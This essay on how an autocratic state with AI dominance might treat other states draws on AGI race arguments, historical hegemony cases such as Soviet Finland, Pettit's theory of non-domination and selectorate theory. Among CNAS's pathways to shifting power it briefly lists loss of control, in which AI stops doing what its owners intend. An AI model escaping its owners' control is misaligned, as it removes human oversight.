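# What an autocratic state with AI dominance would do to other states

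## The question, and what dominance through AI would mean

Since about 2017, American officials, technology executives and policy researchers have argued that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will set political norms for the rest of the world. They usually mean this as a warning about China, a one-party state under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The warning assumes that an autocracy with overwhelming power over other states would use it to make them more like itself. That may be right, but such a state might also settle for obedience, or have little interest in how other countries run themselves. The assumption can be checked against research by historians and political scientists on how dominant states treat weaker ones, and against Beijing's long record of statements and conduct abroad.

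The fullest recent statement of the claim is *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models. Its premise is that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for developing and using it, and that those rules will help determine whose interests the technology serves. Read strictly, this is a claim about how AI is governed. By the middle of the paper the claim is broader, and what is at stake is the chance to shape "the values, rules, and norms of an AI-enabled future".

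Anthropic then sketches two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, the world economy runs on them, and Chinese AI firms compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. In the other version, Washington has failed to act. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing has deployed them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese military hackers have gained further access to infrastructure in most countries. Cheap data centres from Huawei and Alibaba have spread, especially in poorer countries, and give the Party "significant influence over those markets".

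Other countries hardly figure in either version except as customers, partners and targets. Anthropic argues that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent, and that a Chinese lead could strengthen repression around the world. But this concerns governments that are already repressive and want the tools. Anthropic doesn't say what Beijing would ask of a government that does not want them, or whether it would try to replace a democracy that refused. In the bad scenario the two countries are neck and neck, and Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. It therefore never describes a China that nobody can resist, though that prospect gives the warning most of its force.

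Anthropic is also an interested party, since it competes with the Chinese labs it wants Washington to restrict. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. These interests are a reason to ask for the missing steps in the claim, though they don't make it false. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote again about the danger of AI in authoritarian hands in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which mainly called on developers to slow down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replied that the threat from a Chinese lead was "more asserted than demonstrated", and asked how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination.

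### Three fears in one claim

One problem with the claim is that it combines three different fears, which the blog post *China Derangement Syndrome* also distinguishes.

One possibility is conquest or capture, in which the dominant autocracy invades other countries or uses threats, money and hacking to put its own people in charge of them. Its rulers would have to want this, or at least find it useful.

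Dominance could also mean imitation, with China growing so rich and admired that other countries copy its institutions without being forced. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) reports that many American leaders fear a version of this, in which China masters AI first and its system of surveillance and information control spreads across the world by sheer momentum. The precedent it gives is industrial Britain, whose law, language and institutions spread on the strength of its steam engines and looms. But British law reached India and much of Africa through colonial rule, which shows that imitation and conquest are hard to tell apart afterwards.

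The remaining fear is of an autocracy that its own people can never overthrow. Anthropic argues that repression has always needed human enforcers, which has limited its reach, and that powerful AI may remove that need. This is a grave prospect for people in China, but we can infer little from it about how the regime would treat other countries. A regime that nobody can remove might leave its neighbours alone for centuries, or mistreat them for just as long.

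Only conquest and imitation, then, concern other states, and they require different evidence. To judge the risk of conquest, we need to know what the rulers want and what they would gain, but other states could imitate the autocracy even if its rulers did not want to export anything.

### How AI could produce dominance

Most versions of the warning depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A country that had it could add the equivalent of more scientists, engineers and military planners by adding computers. A decisive strategic advantage goes further. It is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could stop its holder from getting its way. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as having advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Dominance here means the ability to make other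 states comply without sacrificing much, whether or not anybody uses that ability.

Such a lead could come suddenly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage. The usual explanation for a sudden lead is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough to improve AI, each generation speeds up the next, and a small head start becomes enormous before rivals can react.

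Dominance could also come gradually. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the RAND research institute, models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI and the hardware they have to run it. Better AI is worth using in more places, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for chips and data centres, which allow still wider use. The spread of knowledge to the follower and the slowness of investment work against this process.

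Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying strengths for these forces. In some, the follower caught up. In others, the feedback passed a threshold, and even a modest early lead compounded into extreme economic dominance. The report's marker for a severe case is a hundredfold gap in income. If two economies start equal and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 5%, the gap reaches a hundredfold after about 22 years. In the model, an intelligence explosion was enough to produce lasting dominance but was not necessary. Early action could delay or prevent a slow divergence, but an explosive one was generally hard to change once it was under way.

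The model is idealised. It assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners keep control of it. It also includes only two blocs, so it omits the countries whose fate is in question here. Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so, and the model covers only capacity.

How fast a state gains dominance still matters to the question of intent. After a sudden jump, a government would hold vast power with habits it had formed under constraint, and other states would have had no time to arm, form alliances or bargain. If the change were gradual, they would adjust year by year, and everybody could watch what the leading state did with each increase in power. Evidence about how Beijing behaves today is therefore a better guide to the gradual case than to the sudden one.

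### Reasons to doubt that either side can break away

Building AGI would not by itself deliver any of this. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), an August report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, sets out five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
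- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where the AI stops doing what its owners intend
- downstream political effects

CNAS stresses that none of these is automatic. To gain wealth or influence from AGI, a state has to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this may prove unworkable. The five also relate to the fears above in different ways. Military capability matters most for conquest. Growth and influence over information could serve coercion or make a country more attractive to copy. Loss of control counts against these fears, because a government that cannot control its own AI would struggle to use it to control others.

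A similar doubt applies to the battlefield. An AGI might find the route through an enemy's prepared defences with the fewest losses, but that route would still be "far from free", according to Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. If so, a state could be sure of winning its wars and still fall short of dominance, because it could not make other states comply without significant losses.

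Drexel doubts that either country will get far enough ahead for the question to arise. To break away, a country would need a breakthrough that it could keep rivals from matching, and there may not be one. Chinese labs have trailed American ones by months, at a fraction of the cost. Drexel also points to the atomic bomb. Many of its developers expected it to give the United States a lasting advantage, but the American monopoly ended after four years.

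The narrow gap is a weaker argument against dominance than it seems, because a few months could contain what used to be years of progress if AI takes over much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic expects this loop to turn an advantage in computing power into a durable lead. The nuclear example is a stronger argument, because it shows that a lead may not last. But even a short lead could matter. CNAS treats the period when one country has AGI and the other does not as a distinct phase, and four years, the length of the American nuclear monopoly, would be ample time to bring down a government.

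### Where the United States and China stand

At the end of 2026, China is about three months behind the United States in AI, by the public record. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December. The best Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only public models, and labs in either country may have better private ones.

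The gap could widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. China is weakest in hardware. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. But China has more strong AI companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

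Analysts disagree about whether Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. Transformer reports that the government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading practical uses through industry and does not mention AGI, and that the state has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that Party documents treat AGI as a tool of international power. CNAS takes a middle position, that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

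On this evidence, the United States is more likely than China to gain a decisive lead, if anyone does. It can still be worth asking what a dominant China would do, even if one doesn't expect China to become dominant.

### Why China, and what the answers could be

China is the main case because no other autocracy comes close to it in AI. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs near the frontier, and the Chinese Communist Party controls the world's largest authoritarian state. China also has an unusually rich record to study, including official doctrine on relations between states and centuries of imperial diplomacy.

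The question also applies beyond China. If the leading democracy turned autocratic, perhaps because a government used AI to free itself from elections and courts, its rulers would have the same power and many of the same incentives. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei has warned of a similar danger and wants absolute limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, so that democracies do not come to resemble the regimes they oppose.

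Autocrats are not the only people who think about changing other countries' governments. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente" strategy. In Transformer's blunt summary, a group of allied countries would take the lead in AI, and authoritarian states would then either convert to liberal democracy in exchange for its economic benefits or face a superior military.

A dominant autocracy could treat other states in several ways. If China were dominant, for example, it could impose a system on South Korea, a nearby democracy and American ally, by deciding who governs in Seoul or under what kind of constitution, and backing the decision with force. It could instead demand deference. South Koreans would still elect their leaders, but American troops would leave, and whoever won would clear important foreign policy decisions with Beijing first. Or China could leave South Korea alone, trade with it,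 and take no more interest in its politics than large countries usually take in those of small and distant ones.

These answers overlap. An order to silence newspapers that criticise Beijing demands deference, but it also interferes in domestic politics, and enough orders of that kind would leave voters with little to decide. A dominant state could also treat countries differently, picking the rulers of one neighbour, expecting deference from the next, and ignoring most of another continent.

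## The ways a dominant state can treat weaker ones

The usual words for relations between strong and weak states are too loose to settle whether an order to silence newspapers in Seoul is a demand for deference or the start of an empire. It helps to ask four questions:

- Who chooses the weaker state's rulers?
- Who decides its form of government, such as whether it holds competitive elections?
- Who sets its foreign policy?
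- Who decides what its citizens may say about the dominant state?

A dominant state can take over any of these decisions and leave the others to the weaker state, so the familiar labels describe different combinations of the decisions it takes over.

### From annexation to non-interference

Annexation is the simplest case. The dominant state makes another state's territory part of its own, and its government then makes all four decisions. It can also annex only part of a country, as the Soviet Union did when it took Finland's eastern borderlands in the 1940s.

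In an empire, the weaker society remains a separate unit, but the dominant state governs it directly or picks its rulers. It may install a colonial governor or give instructions to local leaders who keep their titles. In *Empires* (1986), the political scientist Michael Doyle describes this as control over both the internal and external policy of the weaker society. According to Wikisum's *Doyle*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, a conquered society takes roughly 10 to 20 years to surrender control, and a shorter subjugation does not count as an empire.

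In *China and the Logic of Illiberal Hegemony*, Lim and Ikenberry (2022) contrast empires, which rest on direct control, with hegemonic orders, which consist of relations between sovereign states. A hegemon sets rules for the others but does not govern them. However, formal sovereignty alone does not reliably distinguish the two. Although Poland in 1950 had a flag, an army and a seat at the United Nations, it belonged to an empire by Doyle's definition because Moscow had the final say over who led it.

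Regime imposition means using force or coercion to install or restore a form of government in another state. It is an act, whereas an empire is a lasting relationship, and either can occur without the other. American occupiers drafted a democratic constitution for Japan after 1945, and Japanese voters kept choosing their own governments after the occupation ended in 1952. Britain, by contrast, controlled hundreds of Indian princely states for generations and mostly kept the princes on their thrones.

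A sphere of influence is a region in which one power limits other states' foreign policy and keeps rival powers out. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's view that this control must be weaker than colonial rule but stronger than the leadership of an ordinary alliance. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the *sphere of influence*, the spheres European powers drew in Africa in the late 19th century left local sovereignty intact in theory, but often led to colonisation or a protectorate.

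Jackson (2019), in *Understanding spheres of influence in international politics*, doubts that a sphere of influence is a separate type of hierarchy. On this view, it consists of two practices, control and exclusion, which can occur within an empire, an alliance or a hegemonic order. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask about particular decisions instead of arguing over the label. Below, an unqualified "sphere of influence" means that the weaker states keep their own rulers and form of government.

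In a tributary order, weaker states acknowledge the leading state's rank and receive trade, recognition or protection while governing themselves, as Korea long did under Chinese emperors. The leading state mainly demands acknowledgement, so it may be content with ceremonies and careful language, and may tolerate foreign ties that a power guarding a sphere of influence would forbid. But public insults matter more than they would in a sphere of influence, because they challenge the ranking that the arrangement depends on.

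Non-interference is the principle that a state does not act to change how another governs itself. It covers only domestic government, so a great power that dictated all of its neighbour's alliances but never interfered in its elections could truthfully claim to respect the principle. Leaving a country alone also requires letting it run its own foreign policy.

### Sparta's allies

In the fifth century BC, Sparta and Athens each led a large league of Greek cities. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, reports that Athens gradually took its allies' warships and made them pay tribute in money, except for Chios and Lesbos. Sparta took no tribute, but it made sure that its allies had oligarchies, governments of the few, because these served its interests.

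The passage from Thucydides, who fought in the war and knew both sides, is hard to reconcile with the view that Sparta did not care how its allies governed themselves. Sparta looks like the gentler master if one considers only money, and some modern accounts classify it that way. World History Encyclopedia calls Sparta a hegemon with little interest in its allies' domestic politics, and Athens an imperial power because it forced supervised democracies on its league. Doyle's book has a chapter on the two called "Athens and Sparta: Empire and Hegemony".

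Sparta fixed its allies' form of government but, as far as this passage shows, let local oligarchs decide which of them held office. Where Sparta used force or threats to keep an oligarchy in place, it was imposing a regime, even though it collected no money and sent no governor. Bolmarcich, a historian of Sparta's alliances, argues that Sparta gave its allies different statuses, although strong cities such as Corinth and weaker ones such as Tegea were all called allies.

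### Eastern Europe and Finland

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across most of Eastern Europe. Finland, which had lost two wars to the Soviet Union, kept its elections and its private economy. This may be because Stalin wanted less from Finland.

*Zhdanov in Finland* (Rieber, 1995) uses newly opened Soviet archives to argue against this. Andrei Zhdanov, a member of the Soviet Politburo, chaired the Allied commission that supervised Finland's armistice, and he spent years coaching the Finnish Communists. He wanted them to purge the army and police, redistribute land, nationalise heavy industry, and split or absorb the Social Democrats. Soviet leaders pursued largely the same aims elsewhere in Europe. Rieber concludes that Moscow's intentions for Finland were not exceptional, although the outcome was.

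The Finnish Communists were not capable of taking power. In the 1945 election their alliance won 23.5% of the vote, and Zhdanov told them to demand the ministries of interior, defence and foreign affairs. They got only the interior ministry, and their minister never brought the police under firm party control. They put off land reform and could not interest workers in nationalisation, partly because private firms paid better than the state. In 1948 they lost 11 seats in parliament and their place in the government.

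Moscow could have used force, but Stalin had already rejected a proposal to occupy parts of Finland during the armistice talks. The Red Army had invaded in 1939 expecting a short campaign, but the war was long and embarrassing, with heavy losses. By 1948, Rieber argues, only a civil war could have made Finland communist, and Soviet leaders did not want one on their border. They also had less to fear from Finland than from some other neighbours, because Finnish politicians did not call on the West for help and the Americans and British kept their distance. Zhdanov saw the conservative leader Juho Paasikivi as the main obstacle to a pro-Soviet Finland, but Stalin and Molotov, the foreign minister, thought he was the best person to keep the country from turning anti-Soviet.

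Much of Stalin's correspondence was still closed when Rieber wrote, so the study has stronger evidence for what Zhdanov attempted than for what Stalin would have given up to achieve it. In the archives that were open, Rieber found no evidence of a communist plot to seize power. This corrects *"Finlandization" in Action* (Ekedahl, 1972), a study for the CIA, which refers to a communist coup that the Finns thwarted in 1948.

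The bargain that followed left Finland a democracy with limits. In 1947, under pressure from Moscow and communist demonstrators, it declined to join the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Europe. Moscow then wanted a defence treaty, and preferred the Finns to ask for it. jkpaasikivi.fi's *YYA and the fear of a coup in spring 1948* describes how a Soviet intelligence officer pressed the Finns to propose the treaty, while Paasikivi refused to travel to Moscow as a petitioner. Stalin eventually wrote first and accepted a Finnish draft. The treaty obliged Finland to defend its own territory against an attack by Germany or countries using Germany as a base, but gave Soviet troops no automatic right to enter.

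Finns were less free in domestic politics than the treaty suggests. In 1958, Moscow used a press campaign, diplomatic pressure and economic reprisals to bring down a government it opposed. After that, Ekedahl found, Finnish politicians treated Soviet approval as necessary for taking part in government. Voters moved clearly to the right in 1970, but Moscow made it known that it did not want a different coalition, and the parties formed the same one again. Finland also pulled out of talks on a Nordic customs union at the last minute. The word "Finlandisation" spread in the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to Singleton's *The Myth of 'Finlandisation'*.

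Finland's press had no official censor. But a clause in the peace treaty barred organisations that spread propaganda hostile to the Soviet Union, and editors restrained themselves, prompted often by Finnish officials and occasionally by Soviet ones. So Finns kept their form of government and chose their rulers subject to a Soviet veto, but gave up some control over foreign policy and some freedom to criticise Moscow. The veto gave the Soviet Union more control than it would have in a pure sphere of influence, though far less than it had over Poland or Hungary.

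Moscow also needed less effort to influence Finland than to control Eastern Europe. In Eastern Europe, Soviet security, military and party officials monitored the ruling parties at several levels, and the Soviet Union had to send tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Finland had no Soviet garrison after Moscow gave up its naval base at Porkkala in 1956, and it deferred to Moscow mainly because of trade and the memory of two wars.

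The Finnish case offers two possible lessons, which differ on how a far more powerful state would act. If Finnish democracy survived because of the harm the Soviet Union expected to suffer from using force, a state that could use force with little harm to itself would have less reason to stop where Stalin did. But if Stalin mainly wanted a neighbour that would never join his enemies, Finland gave him that, and a stronger Soviet Union might have accepted the same bargain. Rieber's evidence gives some support to both lessons. Zhdanov plainly wanted a communist Finland, but his superiors were prepared to accept a non-communist one.

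### Different treatment for different countries

In 1940 Zhdanov had helped to install a communist-dominated government in Estonia, which the Soviet Union annexed within weeks. Within a decade, Stalin annexed Estonia, picked the rulers of other neighbours and bargained with Finland. A single label for Soviet foreign policy would leave out most of what mattered to an Estonian or a Finn.

The United States has also treated weaker states unevenly. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) argue that spheres of influence can help stabilise relations between great powers, and point out that wars between Latin American states have been rare. They also acknowledge that the United States has a long history of intervention within its sphere. In 1954, the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president. But when France told American troops to leave in 1966, they left.

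Treatment can also vary by issue within one country. Finland could ignore Zhdanov's advice on land reform for years, but it could not join the Marshall Plan. A dominant China might likewise let South Korea set its own taxes and labour laws, but forbid it to host American bases and punish its newspapers for mocking Chinese leaders. China would probably aim to annex Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory. It might demand little of a distant country in South America except that it have no official ties with Taiwan.

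### Whether a state left alone is free

Suppose that a dominant state did leave a weaker one alone. The philosopher Philip Pettit's work gives a reason to think that the weaker state would still lack something important. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power over you. The argument starts with a slave and a kindly master:

1. A slave is unfree because of the relationship with the master.
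2. Some masters are kind, or lazy, and never interfere with what their slaves do.
3. The slave of such a master is still unfree, because the master could begin to interfere at any time and the slave could not prevent it.
4. A person can therefore be unfree although nobody interferes with them.
5. What makes the slave unfree is the master's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the master uses it.

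If this is right, freedom requires the absence of such power, not just good treatment. But power counts as domination only if it is unchecked. If South Korea invites American troops and can send them home, their presence need not amount to domination.

*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit 2016) extends the argument to relations between states. A people can act together through its state, much as a person acts alone. If another state can interfere with that people's choices at will, it dominates them in the same way a master dominates a slave. Pettit's ideal is a world in which states do not dominate their own members and no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation.

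Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a valid claim not to be dominated from outside. On that view, South Korea would have a claim against a dominant China, but North Korea would not. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this restriction. One reason to doubt it is that people under a dictator gain nothing from being dominated by a foreign state as well, and may then find the dictator harder to remove.

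A dominant state has much the same power as the kindly master. So by Pettit's argument, a dominant China that never troubled South Korea would still dominate it, and so would a dominant United States. US elections and courts give Americans some control over their government, but they give South Koreans none.

Critics can reply that only actual interference harms people. A South Korean who votes in fair elections, says what she likes about Beijing, and never comes under pressure from it has lost nothing she would notice. The argument may also cover too many cases. The United States could have overrun Canada at any time in the past century, yet it would be odd to say that Canadians live like slaves.

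Defenders of Pettit can answer that unused power still changes how people behave. Finland provides some evidence for this. Ekedahl found that people there had stopped asking what Moscow would do in a given case and took a high level of Soviet influence for granted, even as the chance of an invasion fell. But Moscow had brought down a Finnish government in 1958, so Finns had good reason to expect similar treatment again. Someone who thinks that only interference matters can therefore say that Finns were responding to a threat, and that threats are a kind of interference.

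The disagreement is therefore sharpest when the weaker people have no fear at all. The critics seem to have the better argument about welfare in that case, but Pettit is right that the people have no assurance, because their good fortune depends on someone else's preferences and could end when that person changes their mind or dies. Pettit's argument gives a reason to object to dominance itself, but the dominant state's conduct still matters. South Koreans, for example, would care a great deal whether Beijing respected their elections or cancelled them.

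To tell these outcomes apart, an outside observer should look at cases where the weaker state wants something the dominant one dislikes. Calm relations are weak evidence of independence, because a government that has learned what not to attempt can look much like one that nobody controls.

| Treatment | Rulers | Form of government | Foreign policy | Speech about the dominant state | Observable sign |
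|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annexation | Dominant state decides | Dominant state decides | Dominant state decides | Dominant state's law applies | The weaker state's embassies close and foreign courts take over |
| Empire | Dominant state picks them or governs directly | Dominant state decides, but may keep the local form | Dominant state decides | Dominant state can restrict it | Leaders fall when the dominant state turns against them |
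| Regime imposition | Varies; local people may choose within the new system | Dominant state decides by force or coercion | Varies | Varies | A new constitution or ruling party arrives with troops or an ultimatum |
| Sphere of influence | Weaker state chooses | Weaker state chooses | Dominant state sets limits | Mostly free, with some pressure | The government turns down an alliance or trade bloc it wanted to join |
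| Tributary order | Weaker state chooses; dominant state may confer recognition | Weaker state chooses | Mostly its own, within the bounds of deference | Officials avoid open disrespect | Leaders publicly acknowledge rank and receive trade or protection |
| Leaving alone | Weaker state chooses | Weaker state chooses | Weaker state chooses | Citizens speak freely | A party hostile to the dominant state wins office, changes policy and suffers no reprisal |

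## Why dominant states change other states' regimes

Installing a government in another country is expensive, and a strong state can often get what it wants without doing so. The Soviet Union found Finland acceptable as a neighbor even though the communists never took power there. Yet states have repeatedly imposed governments on others. *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen 2002) counts 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which one state used force to promote particular institutions inside another, or about one every two years.

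Researchers offer three main explanations, which can all apply to the same invasion but lead to different expectations about a dominant autocracy. First, rulers may fear that a rival system abroad will encourage their opponents at home. An autocracy with this fear would want to get rid of democracies. Second, rulers may want clients that are easy to control, and a dictator is often easier to deal with than an elected government. An autocracy with this aim would look for compliant rulers of any kind. Third, when one power suddenly rises above the others, it gains the means to remake weaker countries, and those countries gain reasons to copy it. If an autocracy rose fast enough, other countries might adopt its system before it asked them to.

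### Fear of contagion

Political movements often have sympathisers in countries where they do not rule, as Protestants did in the 1550s, liberals in the 1820s and communists in the 1920s. When such a movement takes power in one country, its sympathisers elsewhere learn that it can win, and they may also get refuge, money and weapons from the new government. This puts their own rulers in more danger, even though nobody has attacked them. These rulers can increase repression at home, but the new government would still be there to encourage their opponents. They therefore have a reason to overthrow it, or at least to stop the movement from taking power in another country.

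Rulers who reason like this want to remove the rival system but don't particularly need to replace it with a copy of their own. The argument therefore better explains why they would prevent democracy in other states than why they would export their own system.

The standard example is the Holy Alliance, which the rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia formed in 1815. In January 1820, Spanish officers mutinied and made their king restore the liberal constitution of 1812. By July, rebels in Naples had made their own king accept the same constitution. The Alliance's rulers saw one revolt setting off another, and at Troppau in late 1820 they agreed to use peaceful means, or arms if necessary, "to bring back the guilty state into the bosom of the Great Alliance". In March 1821, rebels in Piedmont demanded the Spanish constitution too. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix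 2011) lists the interventions of the next decades: Naples and Piedmont in 1821, Spain in 1822–23, parts of Italy and Poland in 1830–32, Cracow in 1846, Hungary in 1849, and Tuscany, Modena and Parma between 1849 and 1855.

Only some of the cases on this list are regime imposition in the strict sense. Naples and Spain were separate states, and foreign troops restored the absolute power of their kings, Austrian troops in Naples and French troops in Spain. Poland was under the tsar and Hungary under the Austrian emperor, so there the monarchs were largely holding their own empires together.

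The monarchs also let some revolutions stand. Boix mentions Belgium, which Britain and France protected in the early 1830s. Russia even went to war on the side of Greek rebels against the Ottoman sultan, an established monarch, because it stood to gain from a weaker Ottoman Empire. So strategic interest or the opposition of another great power could outweigh the fear of revolution. A dominant state would not have to worry about such opposition.

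The monarchs were right that revolution could spread from country to country. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (Gunitsky, 2018) counts thirteen democratic waves in a little over two centuries. Some began with upheavals among the great powers, but others spread from one society to another. In 1848, revolts broke out in Palermo, Paris, Vienna and Berlin within ten weeks, and Metternich, the Austrian statesman behind the Troppau agreement, fled to England. By then the monarchs had spent almost 30 years putting down liberal governments, but this had not made liberalism any less attractive.

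Owen's data fit the contagion argument quite well. The 198 cases cluster in three periods, which match the struggle between Catholics and Protestants, the struggle over monarchy that began with the French Revolution, and the contest between communism, fascism and liberal democracy in the 20th century. States with several kinds of regime intervened, many of them repeatedly, and they mostly promoted their own institutions. They also tended to intervene in countries that were already unstable, where a rival movement had a real chance of winning.

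Owen adds that rulers change foreign regimes to gain allies, a motive that has less to do with fear. In an ideologically divided age, a faction abroad that shares a state's ideology will usually side with that state in foreign policy too. A ruler who puts that faction in power gains an ally, even if the ruler does not care about the ideology. Catholic and Protestant princes of the 16th century often had both motives, and it is hard to say which mattered more in a given case.

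Whether a dominant autocracy would overthrow foreign democracies would depend largely on how vulnerable its rulers felt. If it could watch its own citizens so closely that no revolt could succeed, a free press in Seoul would pose little danger to it, and stopping the spread of democratic ideas would be a weak reason to overthrow South Korea's democracy. But rulers who have stayed in power for decades by treating foreign ideas as a threat may keep doing so after the threat has passed.

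### The price of obedience

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with several colleagues, assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office. They depend on a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps them there. This may be a few hundred or a few thousand officers, officials and businessmen in a military dictatorship, but it is a large share of the voters in a democracy. A ruler with a small coalition can reward each member privately with jobs, contracts or bribes. If the coalition has millions of members, private rewards become too small to matter, and the ruler has to offer policies that benefit people in general.

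The theory applies to relations between states as follows:

1. A hegemon wants a concession from a weaker state, such as a naval base or cheap minerals, which people in the weaker state dislike.
2. A ruler who grants it makes the members of the winning coalition worse off.
3. They will support somebody else unless the ruler compensates them.
4. The hegemon therefore has to supply enough aid, money or favours to cover the compensation.
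5. The more people there are in the coalition, the more this costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hegemon must pay each member of the coalition $100 in compensation for the concession. It would pay $100,000 to an autocracy's coalition of 1,000 people, or $100 million to a democracy's coalition of a million. A hegemon that valued the concession at $10 million would therefore buy it from the autocracy, for 1% of its value, but not from the democracy.

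This explains why a hegemon might prefer dictators, but overthrowing a democracy also costs money. Suppose installing a dictator costs $1 billion and the hegemon wants one such concession every year. If each concession is worth $200 million to the hegemon, it gains $100 million a year by dealing with the democracy and $199.9 million a year by dealing with the dictator, and the difference pays for the operation in about ten years. If each concession is worth only $10 million, the hegemon gains $9.9 million a year from the dictator and nothing from the democracy, so the operation takes about a century to pay off. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that the price of obedience gives a hegemon a reason to change a regime only where it repeatedly wants valuable concessions. Any given hegemon probably doesn't want that from most countries.

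The calculation does not depend on the hegemon's own political system. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, argue for looking at which of the target state's policies most affect the intervening leader's political survival. An American president needs results that please American voters, and a foreign government that answers to its own voters may not deliver them. They therefore expected military intervention to do little for democracy in the target, whether the intervener was a democracy, an autocracy or the United Nations, and their data on interventions since the Second World War supported this. The political scientist Alexander Downes, quoted in The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011), similarly explains the poor record of such interventions by saying that "installing pliable dictators is in the intervener's interest".

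Iran is a well-known example. After its parliament nationalised the oil industry in 1951, American and British intelligence helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953. In 1954 the shah's government signed an agreement that let a group of Western companies run the industry and keep half the profits. The shah's government was unlike that of the United States, which did not need Iran to adopt a similar system.

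A dominant China could follow the same logic. It could work through a king, a general or a president who rigs elections, and would have no reason to insist on a Leninist party. In *China, autocratic cooperation and autocratic survival*, Bader (2011) argues that autocratic powers have an extra reason to prefer autocratic clients. Their leaders need private rewards for their supporters at home, and can extract these more easily from other governments that rely on small coalitions. Bader's tests on China support the argument, but it only explains why China would prefer autocracies in general, not why it would export its own system.

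#### What happens when threats replace payment

The thousandfold difference in price depends on the assumption that the hegemon pays, but strong states also make threats, and the calculation for threats is different.

The hegemon could threaten to cut off trade with the same two countries, which would cost each coalition member $150. Conceding would cost each member $100, so members in both countries would rather concede. If they believe the threat, the hegemon pays nothing to either country. Threatening a million people this way costs no more than threatening a thousand, so dealing with a small coalition no longer has an advantage.

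A hegemon that relied on broad economic threats might even find democracies easier to coerce than dictatorships. An embargo hurts the whole population, and an elected government would expect to suffer for it at the next election. A dictator can let the population go without and use what is left to protect the small group whose support he needs. Dictatorships are easier to coerce with threats against particular people, such as freezing a ruling family's foreign bank accounts.

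This objection still leaves two reasons to prefer an autocratic client. Boix points out that an opposition party may win an election and abandon the previous government's bargain with the great power, whereas a dictator, who may owe the job to that power, is more likely to keep it. The great power can repeat its threat after every election, and if threats take little effort, having to do so is only a minor problem.

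The other reason is that a democracy cannot meet some of the hegemon's demands without becoming a different kind of state. On this account, what the hegemon demands matters at least as much as how strong it is. An elected South Korean president could ask American troops to leave, but could not stop newspapers from mocking Chinese leaders without censorship powers that courts and voters would resist. A president who got those powers would no longer be leading the same kind of state. So a dominant autocracy that wanted foreign policy concessions would have little reason to end democracy in Seoul, while one that wanted to silence criticism would have much more.

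### Sudden shifts in world power

Regime changes often come in bursts, which neither contagion nor the difficulty of securing obedience explains. In *Aftershocks* (2017), Seva Gunitsky traces the bursts of the 20th century to "hegemonic shocks", moments when a great power suddenly rises or falls. The rising power's form of government then spreads, while the declining power's retreats. Two other political scientists criticise the book, and Gunitsky replies, in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019).

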